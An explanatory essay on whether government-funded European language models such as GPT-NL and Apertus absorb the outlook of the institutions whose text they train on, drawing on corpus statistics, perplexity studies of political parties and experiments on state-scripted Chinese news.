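# Do state-built language models inherit the outlook of the institutions behind them?

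## What state-built models are, and what inheriting an outlook would mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how it continues. Companies make most of the well-known ones, but in recent years governments and publicly funded consortia have begun to train their own, including Apertus in Switzerland and GPT-NL in the Netherlands. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) surveyed regions that hold about 85% of the world's population and found government funding for national models in Brazil, Sweden, Singapore and Thailand.

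States usually build their own models for sovereignty, which Belli (2026) defines in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. But the public bodies involved also have their own views and habits. Parliaments, courts and ministries write large amounts of text, some of which goes into the models, and some of these bodies pay for the work or make the rules. A model carries an imprint if its answers tilt measurably in a direction that researchers can trace to one of these source institutions. Whether that happens, and by what path, depends partly on how developers build the model.

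### From text to chatbot

Training starts with cutting text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Long words break into several tokens, so some languages take more computing to process. The developers of the German model Teuken built their own tokenizer, the software that does the cutting. They report in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that it lowered training costs, especially for languages such as German, Finnish and Hungarian.

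Pretraining comes next, and takes by far the most computing. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did follow. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce the penalty. Nobody marks any sentence as true or any opinion as sound. The parameters come to hold whatever patterns help prediction, including grammar, facts, and how a ministry's letter tends to go on after the words "the government takes the view that".

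This stage produces a base model. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium co-funded by the EU, released one called Prelude 9B in December 2026. According to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026), Prelude only predicts the next piece of text. It has not learned to follow instructions and has no safety filters, and its makers advise against using it as a chatbot without further training. A base model may well respond to a question with another question, because questions often come in lists.

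Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many then train the model further toward answers that people, or another model, rated higher. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. According to slides from GPT-NL (2026), the Dutch team pretrained on about 540 billion tokens, in three passes of roughly a month and a half each on 88 graphics chips. Fine-tuning used about 170 million tokens and took some 12 hours on 32 chips. The team also collected about 10,000 examples from pairs of annotators, with one writing the instruction and the other the answer.

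### The models and their makers

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Public support was more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer and money from the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities. Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, also contributed. In the launch announcement, EPFL's *Apertus*, the partners name transparency, responsibility and multilinguality as the Swiss values behind the model. They meant the model as a foundation for others to adapt for business and research, which is why Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* rejects the label "Switzerland's ChatGPT".

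The current version, Apertus 1.5, dates from 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026) and handles images and sound as well as text. Some of its users work close to government. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a translation service for sensitive documents in the canton of Ticino and a Basel newsroom whose journalists search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position.

GPT-NL comes from three non-profit Dutch bodies: the applied research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, which provides computing to universities. The economic affairs ministry funded it with €13.5 million, according to TNO's *GPT-NL*. At the start of the project, in TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), the partners promised AI "in accordance with Dutch and European values and guidelines". TNO now lists four values: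 trustworthy, transparent, reciprocal and sovereign. "Reciprocal" means that the publishers and archives that supply data get a share of the revenue and a say through a Content Board. In Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the team said it has in mind specialised uses in organisations that want control over their data, and does not aim to rival the largest international models.

The interior ministry leads the current phase. Public services will get the model first and commercial users later, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). Version 1.0 has been in closed testing since February 2026, and the ministry is one of the testers. CENL, the association of Europe's national libraries, reports that a public version should follow at the end of the year.

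The other European projects have published less about their choices, but they fit the same pattern:

- **EuroLLM.** Ten universities, institutes and companies, from Lisbon to Edinburgh, developed it, and the model card of EuroLLM gives the European Union as funder. The current model has 22 billion parameters and covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The University of Edinburgh expects uses from public services to private enterprise, and says that versions for speech and images will follow.
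- **Salamandra.** The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) trained it from scratch in three sizes, which the model card *Salamandra 7B* lists as 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. It belongs to ALIA, a family of models that BSC's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) calls "100% publicly funded" and offers to citizens, administrations, universities and companies. The newest version is ALIA-40b-Instruct. Its model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, includes a last training stage for "human preferences and safety".
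- **Minerva.** A research group at Sapienza University in Rome built it with money from Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan and time on the public supercomputer Leonardo, according to Sapienza's *The Italian way to future chatbots*. The current form is ChatMinerva, an assistant that Sapienza runs with its spin-off company Babelscape and presents as open, transparent and fully controllable. A successor, Minerva 2, has a public computing grant and, in EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2*, a brief to serve companies and institutions.
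- **Teuken.** This 7-billion-parameter model came out of OpenGPT-X, a German consortium under two Fraunhofer research institutes. The economy ministry funded the project, whose budget TelecomTalk's *Deutsche Telekom Launches Open-Source AI Model for European Languages* puts at about €14 million. Its developers wanted to cover all 24 official EU languages, as they write in *Progress Report* (2024), and Deutsche Telekom offers it to businesses and public authorities. The same ministry has since put about €20 million into a newer project, Soofi, which is in testing according to L3S's *Soofi Enters Testing Phase with Its Language Model*.

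Most of the values on these lists concern how a developer makes a model: with open data, with publishers' consent, in many languages, under domestic control. They don't specify how the model should answer a question about rents or asylum. A few phrases bear more directly on what a model should say. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) wants an AI that is "egalitarian and inclusive", and in L3S's *SOOFI Launches* the institute's director, Wolfgang Nejdl, calls for models that "respect European values" and for "cultural and ethical alignment". Even these are too general to identify a model's political position, so anyone who wants to know its outlook has to look at its answers.

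### What "outlook" can mean

Suppose a user asks whether the state should cap rents in large cities, in a country whose government opposes a cap.

Asked whether rents should be capped, one model replies, "Yes. Landlords profit from the shortage, and tenants need protection now." That answer leans toward some parties' positions. An answer that caps stifle construction, and that the state should keep out of the market, would lean the other way. A single answer proves little, because partisan leaning is a pattern of agreeing more closely with some parties than with others over many questions.

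Another replies: "No. The cabinet has examined the proposal and advises against it, and its reasons are sound." This is deference to government, and it looks right-wing only because of who is in office. If an election brought in a cabinet that favoured the cap, and the model had text from after the election, the same deference would produce a yes.

The remaining possible answer takes no side: "A cap would need a basis in statute. The legislature would have to show that it is proportionate, and weigh tenants' interest in affordable housing against owners' property rights." Here the outlook lies in the framing, which treats a dispute over who should pay for scarce housing as a matter of procedure, legality and the balance of interests. A civil servant would probably call the answer neutral, but a tenants' campaigner might say, with some justification, that it avoids the question, since it sets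 tests for the proposed change that it does not apply to the present rules.

These tendencies can occur separately or together, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Under a conservative cabinet, a deferential model and a conservative one may give identical answers to a whole list of questions, and only a change of government or a comparison across countries would distinguish them. A questionnaire that asks for agreement or disagreement can miss the institutional framing altogether, because it doesn't allow answers such as "it would need a basis in statute". Yet this framing is the tendency one would most expect from training on laws and judgments. Parliamentary debates differ from those texts because they contain the opposition's speeches as well as the minister's.

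### How an outlook could get in

The first route is the pretraining text. If pretraining on official text shifts a model's answers, the shift can happen without anyone deciding that it should. The developers may have wanted only clean, well-written Dutch or Spanish text that they could lawfully use. People who speak of a model "inheriting" an outlook usually mean this route, because no one has to instruct the model to adopt the outlook. An outlook that came from the pretraining text should already be present in the base model.

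A model could also inherit an outlook without memorizing any particular document. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes training Apertus with a modified objective that strongly suppresses word-for-word recall, and reports that its performance on other tasks held up. An inherited outlook could plausibly survive this training too, because it would rest on patterns across thousands of documents.

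Post-training is the second route, and here people choose how the model should answer. They write example answers, pick the better of two, or set a standard for answers to meet, as the Apertus team did in the Swiss AI Charter. These people need not be officials. More than 1,000 people took part in the Spanish ministry's contest to improve the behaviour of ALIA's 40-billion-parameter model, and Babelscape used conversations from the public trial of Minerva 7B to improve its successor. An outlook acquired this way comes from whoever chose the examples, and may have nothing to do with the state's archives.

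The third route is law. A legislature or regulator can require some answers and forbid others, regardless of who built the model. Bondarenko and colleagues list China's content moderation mechanisms among the forms of AI regulation they found. European rules have so far affected these models mainly through their training data. The Apertus team dropped web pages whose owners had opted out, with the EU's AI Act in mind, and the GPT-NL team removed email addresses and telephone numbers and wrote special filters for information about public figures. These steps don't prescribe opinions, although filtering information about public figures could affect a model's answers about politicians.

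The distinction affects what can be done about an imprint. Developers can change the mix of training text or rewrite the post-training examples, but only lawmakers can change the law.

The training data of the main European state-built models does not consist of text from the state, or at least has not been shown to. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compiled the Apertus pretraining corpus "solely from web data", and an appendix to their report covers possible Swiss sources that are "not currently used in pretraining". GPT-NL does draw on public bodies, such as the Dutch central bank and the Utrecht archives, but it also uses the archives of the country's news publishers, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). About 80% of Prelude's training text is English, mathematics and program code.

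A company's model can also take in a state's text. The translation department of the European Commission took Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French firm Mistral AI, and continued its pretraining on Euramis, the EU institutions' own multilingual text collection. The department chose this over fine-tuning so that training would update the whole model. Slator, a news service for the translation industry, reports that the resulting model came out in July 2026 and beat the original Mixtral in every language tested, on a benchmark drawn from EU institutional texts. The Commission describes the Euramis data as "aligned with core European values", which comes close to saying that the text carries an outlook. But the benchmark measures competence with EU subjects, and a model can become more accurate about the Union's farm rules without becoming more favourable to them. Commercial developers can also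 take in state text without the Commission's help, because parliaments and ministries publish on the open web, and any company that trains on a broad crawl of it will collect some of what they publish.

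## How much official text the models read, and what it contains

GPT-NL provides the clearest data on how much official text a state-built model is trained on, because its developers have published a token count for every public collection they used. Official text means laws, court decisions, parliamentary records and administrative documents. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports just over 36 billion Dutch tokens in the public part of the corpus, grouped here by kind of source.

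| Source | Dutch tokens (billions) | Share of public Dutch text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents of municipal and provincial councils and water boards | 14.1 | 39% |
| Official announcements, including laws | 2.8 | 8% |
| Released government documents (Woogle) | 2.6 | 7% |
| Court rulings | 2.3 | 6% |
| Papers of the House of Representatives | 1.3 | 4% |
| EU documents, laws and parliamentary texts | 0.7 | 2% |
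| Government information, planning and audit bodies | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| **Official text, total** | **23.9** | **66%** |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated | 6.2 | 17% |
| National library, out-of-copyright texts | 2.4 | 7% |
| National and regional archives | 1.7 | 5% |
| Sentences generated from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4% |
| Belgian company bylaws | 0.7 | 2% |
| School materials, science and web pages | 0.2 | 0.5% |

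Official text therefore makes up about two-thirds of the public Dutch text, and the share changes little under a narrower or broader definition of "official". Leaving out the EU material lowers it to 64%. Adding the archives and the company bylaws published in Belgium's official journal raises it to 72%. More than half of the official text comes from local government.

The developers also trained on text that they are not allowed to republish. Van Oort and colleagues put it at about 25 billion Dutch tokens, from the news publishers and other partners. According to TNO, the publishers and the news agency ANP account for more than 20 billion of these. Including this text lowers the official share of all Dutch text to about 39%. The true share is slightly higher, because some of the licensed text is also official. GPT-NL's list of contributors includes the Dutch central bank, and the Dutch Language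 Institute's contribution includes proceedings of the European Parliament and Queen Beatrix's speeches from the throne.

Dutch official text makes up a much smaller share of the full corpus, at 4.4% of about 549 billion tokens. Program code accounts for 42% and English for 38%. English, German and Danish versions of EU documents add another 18 billion tokens, which brings official text in all languages to just under 8%.

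The 39% figure would matter most if a model learned about Dutch politics only from Dutch text, but the 4.4% and 8% figures become more relevant if it carries attitudes over from English.

### What the training schedule did to the shares

The share of a type of text in the corpus can differ from its share in training, because developers repeat some text and skip some. The GPT-NL team repeated Dutch text heavily. *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), the project's description of its training, reports a target of 25% Dutch for the three main passes, although Dutch was only 11% of the available text. Over the whole run, the model read 447 billion Dutch tokens out of 1,979 billion, or 23%.

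The team repeated some kinds of Dutch text more than others. When training began in June 2025, it had only 21 billion Dutch tokens and used them 6.75 times over to reach its target. About 15 billion of those tokens were labelled "high quality". The council documents have that label, and their 14.1 billion tokens could account for nearly the whole category. High-quality Dutch made up 98 billion of the 560 billion tokens in the first pass. Dutch official text was therefore probably about a sixth of what the model read in those first weeks, roughly four times its share of the finished corpus.

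New Dutch text, including the newspapers, arrived during the first pass. In the second and third passes, the team used the older high-quality Dutch once per pass (21 billion tokens, 4% of the total) and the newer high-quality Dutch 2.74 times (67 billion, 13%). The balance between official prose and journalism therefore reversed during training.

The training then ended with a shorter phase, called annealing, for which the team planned to use only Dutch and English text labelled high-quality. Staff assigned the labels by hand to whole collections, based on the source's reputation, how recent it was and how clean the text was. The criteria did not include political balance. Staff rated the council documents high, as "professionally written transcripts with high expected accuracy", and also gave national and regional newspapers a high rating. They put Woogle in the lower categories, along with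 the historical archives, where scanning errors are common.

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues describe official government documentation as typical high-quality text, so the court rulings, announcements and parliamentary papers probably belong in that category. If so, official text made up around 45% of the high-quality Dutch, compared with 39% of all Dutch. It is unclear how much of this Dutch the model read in the final phase, because the published figures conflict. The target for Dutch was 35%, but one table gives 73 billion of 379 billion tokens (19%), and another repeats the figures for the second and third passes (22%).

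Risk also affected the weights. Before approving a collection, the team assessed it for risks such as offensive language, personal information or poor quality, and van Oort and colleagues write that riskier collections would generally be repeated less. Council minutes and rulings are formal and polite, so they will mostly pose little risk of offensive language, and a precaution against harmful language therefore also favours institutional prose.

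### Why official text takes up so much of the Dutch corpus

Copyright explains most of what the public corpus contains. A language model might legally count as a derivative work of its training text, meaning a transformed version of it. Courts have not settled this, and Van Oort and colleagues chose the cautious reading. They therefore excluded texts whose licences forbid derivatives. They also excluded texts whose licences forbid commercial use, since the model should be open to commercial users. "Share-alike" licences would oblige the developers to release the model on the same terms as the text, so they left out texts under those licences too, including Wikipedia. That left text in the public domain and text under the two most permissive Creative Commons licences.

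Almost nothing on the Dutch web passes this test. The team, with the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven, searched seven snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pages with a Creative Commons licence. They found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens, but many of the licences were too restrictive, and some applied only to the icons on a page. Removing these and checking the largest sites by hand left 37 million words, about 0.1% of the public Dutch text.

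Public bodies publish a great deal and are willing to share it. Most of the new Dutch collections came from cooperation with government, courts, archives and research institutes. The Open State Foundation, which promotes open government data, gathered several of them with the owners' explicit consent. VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, supplied the council documents. Security Delta's *VNG recommends language model GPT-NL to municipalities* reports that VNG also recommends the finished model to its members, so municipalities are both the largest source of public Dutch text and likely users of the model.

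TNO's *System Architecture Document* (2025) on data curation describes the training data as either openly licensed or used with explicit consent. Digital Government's account simplifies this slightly, describing the data as text "for which explicit permission has been granted". An open licence lets anyone reuse a text, but the author may never have considered its use in language models.

Besides complying with the law, the developers wanted a model that summarises, simplifies and answers questions from documents a user supplies. For those tasks, broad knowledge of the world matters less than clean prose. They also avoided forums such as Reddit, and most of the web, because of the offensive and discriminatory opinions there. All these criteria favour institutions that write carefully and publish freely, though they don't amount to a decision to give the model an official outlook.

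### Apertus and the other models

The GPT-NL team asked for permission and kept almost none of the Dutch web. The Apertus team, which took the same European rules into account, treated a web page as usable unless the owner had objected. It checked the sites that supply the most text for instructions blocking AI crawlers, and dropped blocked sites from all earlier snapshots as well. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

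The resulting corpus has 15 trillion tokens, almost all from filtered web pages, with some code and mathematics. The only parliamentary text the developers added separately is in a set of translation pairs, partly from the European Parliament, which they included in the last stage. The whole set has 21 billion tokens, at most 0.14% of the total. The crawl will also have picked up some pages from ministries and parliaments, but the developers list their web data by language and quality, not by publisher, so their figures don't show how much of it is official text.

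The model's developers left out a collection of Swiss texts, much of it official, to keep pretraining "as neutral as possible". They had gathered 9.1 billion tokens of court decisions, later cut by half, and 579 million tokens of federal parliamentary proceedings, including debates and descriptions of motions and petitions. With Swiss web pages and texts in Romansh, the country's smallest national language, the collection came to about 6.8 billion tokens after the cut. The developers published it for others to use in adapting the model.

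That decision is hard to reconcile with the Dutch one. The Dutch team welcomed court rulings and parliamentary papers as a source of clean text, while the Apertus team saw them as a possible threat to neutrality. The Swiss material would have added little text, less than 0.05% of pretraining if used once. But developers can repeat a small collection several times if they want more of a language, as the Dutch team did. The exclusion was also only partial, because the Swiss web pages came from the same crawl that Apertus trained on.

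EuroLLM's training data is similar to that of Apertus. Its developers trained the current version on about 4 trillion tokens, most of them from the web, and official text comes mainly from translations. They list 37 sources of sentence pairs, about ten of which are from the EU or the United Nations, including the European Parliament, the European Central Bank, the Court of Auditors and the Commission's translators. They give no token counts for these official sources. EU institutions publish the same text in many languages, which makes their translations useful for developers who want a model to handle Maltese or Estonian.

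The fourth case is a text collection, *Common Corpus* (2025), from the PleIAs team. It contains about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text, and the GPT-NL developers took much of their English, German and code from it. Its legal section includes 6.8 million American court cases going back to 1658, 57,000 pieces of EU legislation, 24.6 billion tokens of French open data and 7.1 billion of European open data. The two open-data sets make up about 1.6% of the collection. Strict licensing therefore doesn't always produce a corpus with as large a share of official text as the Dutch one. Far more old books and newspapers are available in English than in Dutch, and most of the 8 billion Dutch tokens in *Common Corpus* are about 140 years old.

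### What the different kinds of text contain

**Debates and council papers.** A parliamentary debate contains the minister's defence of a bill and the opposition's attack on it, often in equally polished language. A model that learns to continue such transcripts has to learn both. If official text were all debate, a model would probably learn the range of respectable party opinion from it more than any single position. But much of the large council collection, which covers public hearings and decision documents from about 350 municipalities, provinces and water boards, is not debate. The sample that de Oliveira Filho and colleagues print introduces an outside consultancy's report, with recommendations to the city of Zwolle about its economy. It ends by inviting the reader's remarks and ideas, but presupposes that the municipality should have an economic policy.

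**Statutes and rulings.** These texts set out what people must do, or what a court has decided the law requires. A statute's wording keeps no trace of any disagreement in the legislature that passed it. In a ruling, the judge normally sets out both sides' claims, then decides for one side and gives reasons in terms of competence, proportionality and evidence. Van Oort and colleagues count more than 750,000 Dutch court documents from this century, and note that many use the same section titles and similar opening and closing phrases. This regularity makes the text easier for a model to predict, and therefore to learn.

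In administrative documents such as permits and decision letters, an official writes on behalf of the authority. The sample from Woogle concerns an environmental permit. By law, the authority can grant it only if the applicant makes a plausible case that at least one of several criteria applies. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants something, as the imagined answer about rent caps does. If GPT-NL ever answers political questions this way, documents like these would be an obvious possible cause.

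The archive texts are at least 100 years old, and often several decades older. They include books, newspapers and letters as well as government papers, and some are records of the Dutch East India Company, which traded and ruled in Asia in the 17th and 18th centuries. Any state outlook in these texts would be that of a state that no longer exists. The developers acknowledge that the archives contain a lot of harmful content, but kept them because they record Dutch history and culture. The archive texts were labelled low quality, which should have kept them out of the final phase. About 8% of the text in the National Archive's collection has scanning errors, which makes it harder to learn from.

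The same document can also appear in the council papers, in Woogle and among the official announcements, because the team did not remove duplicates across collections. This means there is less distinct official text than the totals suggest, but its weight in training is the same because the model trains on every copy.

### Whose speech is missing

Most people in the Netherlands never write council papers, and the public Dutch text has no large collection of their informal speech. The only large body of informal speech it contains is a set of YouTube transcripts, machine-translated from English and Spanish videos. The published sample is about the week's biggest gains and losses among cryptocurrencies.

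The licensed part fills some of the gaps. Newspapers quote tenants, strikers and campaigners, though journalists choose the quotations. The Language Institute's material includes recorded conversations, interviews and phone calls, much of it from before 2003. Another contributor is a travel-blog site. But forum discussions and ordinary websites are almost entirely absent, and Wikipedia appears only within an older collection from the Language Institute. Most Dutch fiction from the last hundred years is also missing because of the copyright rules described above, unless a partner supplied it.

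The people with the most at stake in a decision often appear only in the authority's words. The official who rejects an objection to a permit also summarises it, and a defendant's account reaches the corpus through the court's judgment. Public hearings are an exception because residents speak for themselves, but those who speak are unlikely to be typical residents.

Web text is not a neutral standard either. It overrepresents people who post a lot and includes opinions that the GPT-NL team had good reasons to avoid. But training on a broad crawl also trains a model to predict text by many people with no link to an institution.

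### How predictable models find different parties

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) examines whether it matters politically whose text a model was trained on. It measures how well models predict texts by politicians from many parties, rather than asking the models for their opinions.

Their main measure is perplexity. Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to each successive token yields the probability of the whole text, P(t). For a text of L tokens,

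perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t)).

If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the model. The exponent is the penalty that training reduces, averaged over the text and expressed in bits. Perplexity can therefore be measured on base models, which often can't answer a questionnaire sensibly.

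Because models split text into tokens differently, Lerner and Yvon also divided the penalty by the number of characters. Longer texts were still more predictable per character, so for the national data they matched the parties' texts by length before comparing them.

The study covered five base models and the instruction-tuned version of each: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The texts, in 37 languages, came from party manifestos since 2018, debates in national parliaments since 2022, and European Parliament proceedings from 2009 to 2011 in 21 languages. In most languages, the party explained a statistically significant part of the differences in the texts' predictability. The main exceptions were languages with few texts per party.

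To see which parties' manifestos the models predicted best, the researchers grouped manifestos in ten languages into five party families and ranked the families within each language. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable got 0, so a model that treated the families evenly would average 2 points for each.

| Party family | Average score across the ten models |
|---|---|
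| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The nationalist result holds for every model and at both stages of training. It isn't a simple left-right gradient, because conservatives score above liberals and the further left. In the European Parliament, the two largest groups, the centre-left and the centre-right, had the most predictable speeches. With the base version of the largest Llama model, their speeches had perplexities of 17.7 and 17.8, against 21.7 for speeches by members outside any group. The gap is modest, with the latter carrying about 7% more information per token.

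Lerner and Yvon conclude that models favour the traditional parties over smaller ones, but the Europe of Freedom and Democracy group, a small Eurosceptic one, had a perplexity of 17.9 in the same model, almost level with the two largest groups. In Portugal, the researchers single out the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega as the hardest to predict. This is clear for Chega's manifestos, but in the parliamentary debates the small left party Livre and the conservative CDS were slightly harder than either for the largest Llama base model to predict. The Socialists were the easiest to predict in those debates, and they were also in government in 2022. Their low score could partly reflect how ministers talk, and so indicate familiarity with government as much as with social democracy.

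It is also unclear why the differences arise. The developers of these models have not published their training data, so Lerner and Yvon could not check whether the models were trained on more text from some parties than from others. They cite earlier work by Ceron and colleagues, who ran a left-right classifier over English training text and found that most of it leaned left, but that would not explain why conservatives do better than liberals. Style could also matter, because a model trained on a lot of administrative text will more easily predict the language of a party that writes in a similar style, whatever the party proposes.

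For each model, the researchers compared the perplexity of the eight European groups' speeches with the quality of the model's translations of them, across 420 language pairs. With the original sentence supplied as context, the rank correlation between perplexity and COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, was between −0.64 and −0.95. Groups whose words the model predicted less well tended to get worse translations. With only eight groups, a single one can change such a correlation considerably, but it was negative in every case. A parliament that used one of these models to translate its debates would probably serve some of its members better than others.

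Perplexities in the base and instruction-tuned versions were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97 or higher for the European groups. Lerner and Yvon infer that this kind of unfairness comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning barely changes it. The inference is reasonable for predictability, but we can learn little from it about the opinions models express. A model can predict a nationalist speech very well and still argue against it when asked, and developers can train it to do so without making the speech less predictable.

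The study also acknowledges that it tested no model above 70 billion parameters, that it used only formal political language, and that some of the texts may have been in the training data. The last limit would be a serious problem in repeating the test on state-built models. GPT-NL, Apertus and EuroLLM all trained on text from the European Parliament, so low perplexity on its proceedings might show only that they had already trained on them. Manifestos or debates from after the end of training would be a fairer test. For GPT-NL, council debates from after 2025 would show whether training on so much municipal text has made the language of some local parties more predictable to the model than that of others.

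## Whether training on institutional text changes a model's answers

To find out whether an institution's text changes a model's answers, researchers have to train a model on the text and compare its answers before and after, because they can't tell from perplexity.

### Experiments with partisan text

In an early test, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on six partisan collections of news and social media text. Left-leaning text from Reddit produced a large shift in RoBERTa, from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale of social values where lower numbers are more liberal. Most of the other shifts were small. News text, for example, moved RoBERTa's social values by 0.64 points on average and its economic values by 0.90. The researchers thought the size of the collections and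 the length of training might explain why the models moved so little.

Later experiments fine-tuned larger models on text chosen for its opinions. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), GPT-3.5 moved to the right on four political tests after fine-tuning on 6.8 million tokens drawn from conservative magazines, conservative authors, and right-leaning answers generated for the experiment. *PoliTune* (2024) reports a similar shift for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A developer can therefore deliberately make a model partisan, but text collected for its clean prose may not have the same effect.

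*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often changed models' scores on a popular political test significantly, whatever the training text was about. A change in score after training is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has picked up the outlook of the text. An experiment also needs a second model that has had the same amount of training on other text.

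Other researchers leave the models as they are and look for the source of their stances in the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified the stances in several open training corpora on eight policy issues and compared them with the stances of models trained on those corpora. The correlation was 0.88. It also held for most of the base models, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. However, eight issues are few, and the corpora had very similar stances. None of the models had been trained on text that leaned the other way, so the study couldn't test whether such text would produce different stances.

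### State-scripted news in the training data

The most thorough evidence on text from a state is in *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. Five of its six studies concern China, where the state's role in the news is unusually easy to trace. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and earlier research by some of the same team had identified about 530,000 articles that probably follow them. The researchers added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries approved news. They call both sets of articles state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for publication.

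**Study 1** looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web crawls, which contains 189 million Chinese documents. The researchers counted every sequence of five words in each document and treated the counts as a vector. The similarity of two documents with vectors a and b is then

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 if they share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. The team treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored just above it, and judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying.

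About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was much higher for politics, at 3.3% to 24% of the documents that mention particular leaders or institutions. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one, but that ratio compares text matches with web addresses. It falls to about 12 to one when Wikipedia is also counted by text matches.

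Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. Most shared some passages with a scripted article rather than reprinting it, because official phrases had spread across the Chinese web. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's and a machine manufacturer's. A developer who blocked every government site would still have collected most of this language.

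Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so in **study 2** the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text, and about as many that are typical of the other text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and asked them to continue it. The researchers counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one, and divided by the length of the longer ending. If the result was below 0.4, they considered the phrase memorised.

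The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a share as of the ordinary ones. The state-coordinated phrases seem to be harder to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single continuation in CulturaX, against 44% of the ordinary openings. The models had therefore very probably trained on state-coordinated text, although memorising a phrase doesn't show that a model's answers favour the views it expresses.

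### Training Llama on three kinds of Chinese text

**Study 3** is the actual training experiment. It used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, and so on almost no Chinese state media. The researchers continued its pretraining in three separate versions:

- one on scripted news articles
- one on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
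- one on Chinese web pages of similar length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated text

The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then fine-tuned all the copies and the original Llama on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against the original's on 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. A copy that had not changed would win about half the time.

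After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training used no more than 3.3 million tokens. GPT-NL's public corpus contains about 7,000 times as much Dutch official text.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 examples of web text. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news also answered no, and described China as a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". Single answers are noisy, however. When asked whether local elections are fair, the version trained on web text gave only praise, while the version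 trained on unscripted news listed several problems.

The two comparison versions control for the possibility that any further training can move a model's answers. They also show that subject matter doesn't explain the result, since the unscripted articles covered similar topics in the same years. Scripted articles repeat the same wording and probably also praise the government more, but the experiment doesn't show which of these properties matters.

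The shift was largest in Chinese and smaller in English. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. Translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the shift, so a fairly small amount of post-training can hide part of pretraining's effect. Repeating the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 led to the same conclusions.

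One of the journal's referees objected that the experiment doesn't resemble commercial training. Companies mix state text with neutral and critical text, whereas the experiment used small models trained on almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that state text is not a small fraction of the material about leaders and institutions, but conceded that nobody outside the companies can reproduce their training. They also point out that models retain late training text better than early text, and that the state's text came last in their experiment. They therefore advise caution about this result in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for a general audience.

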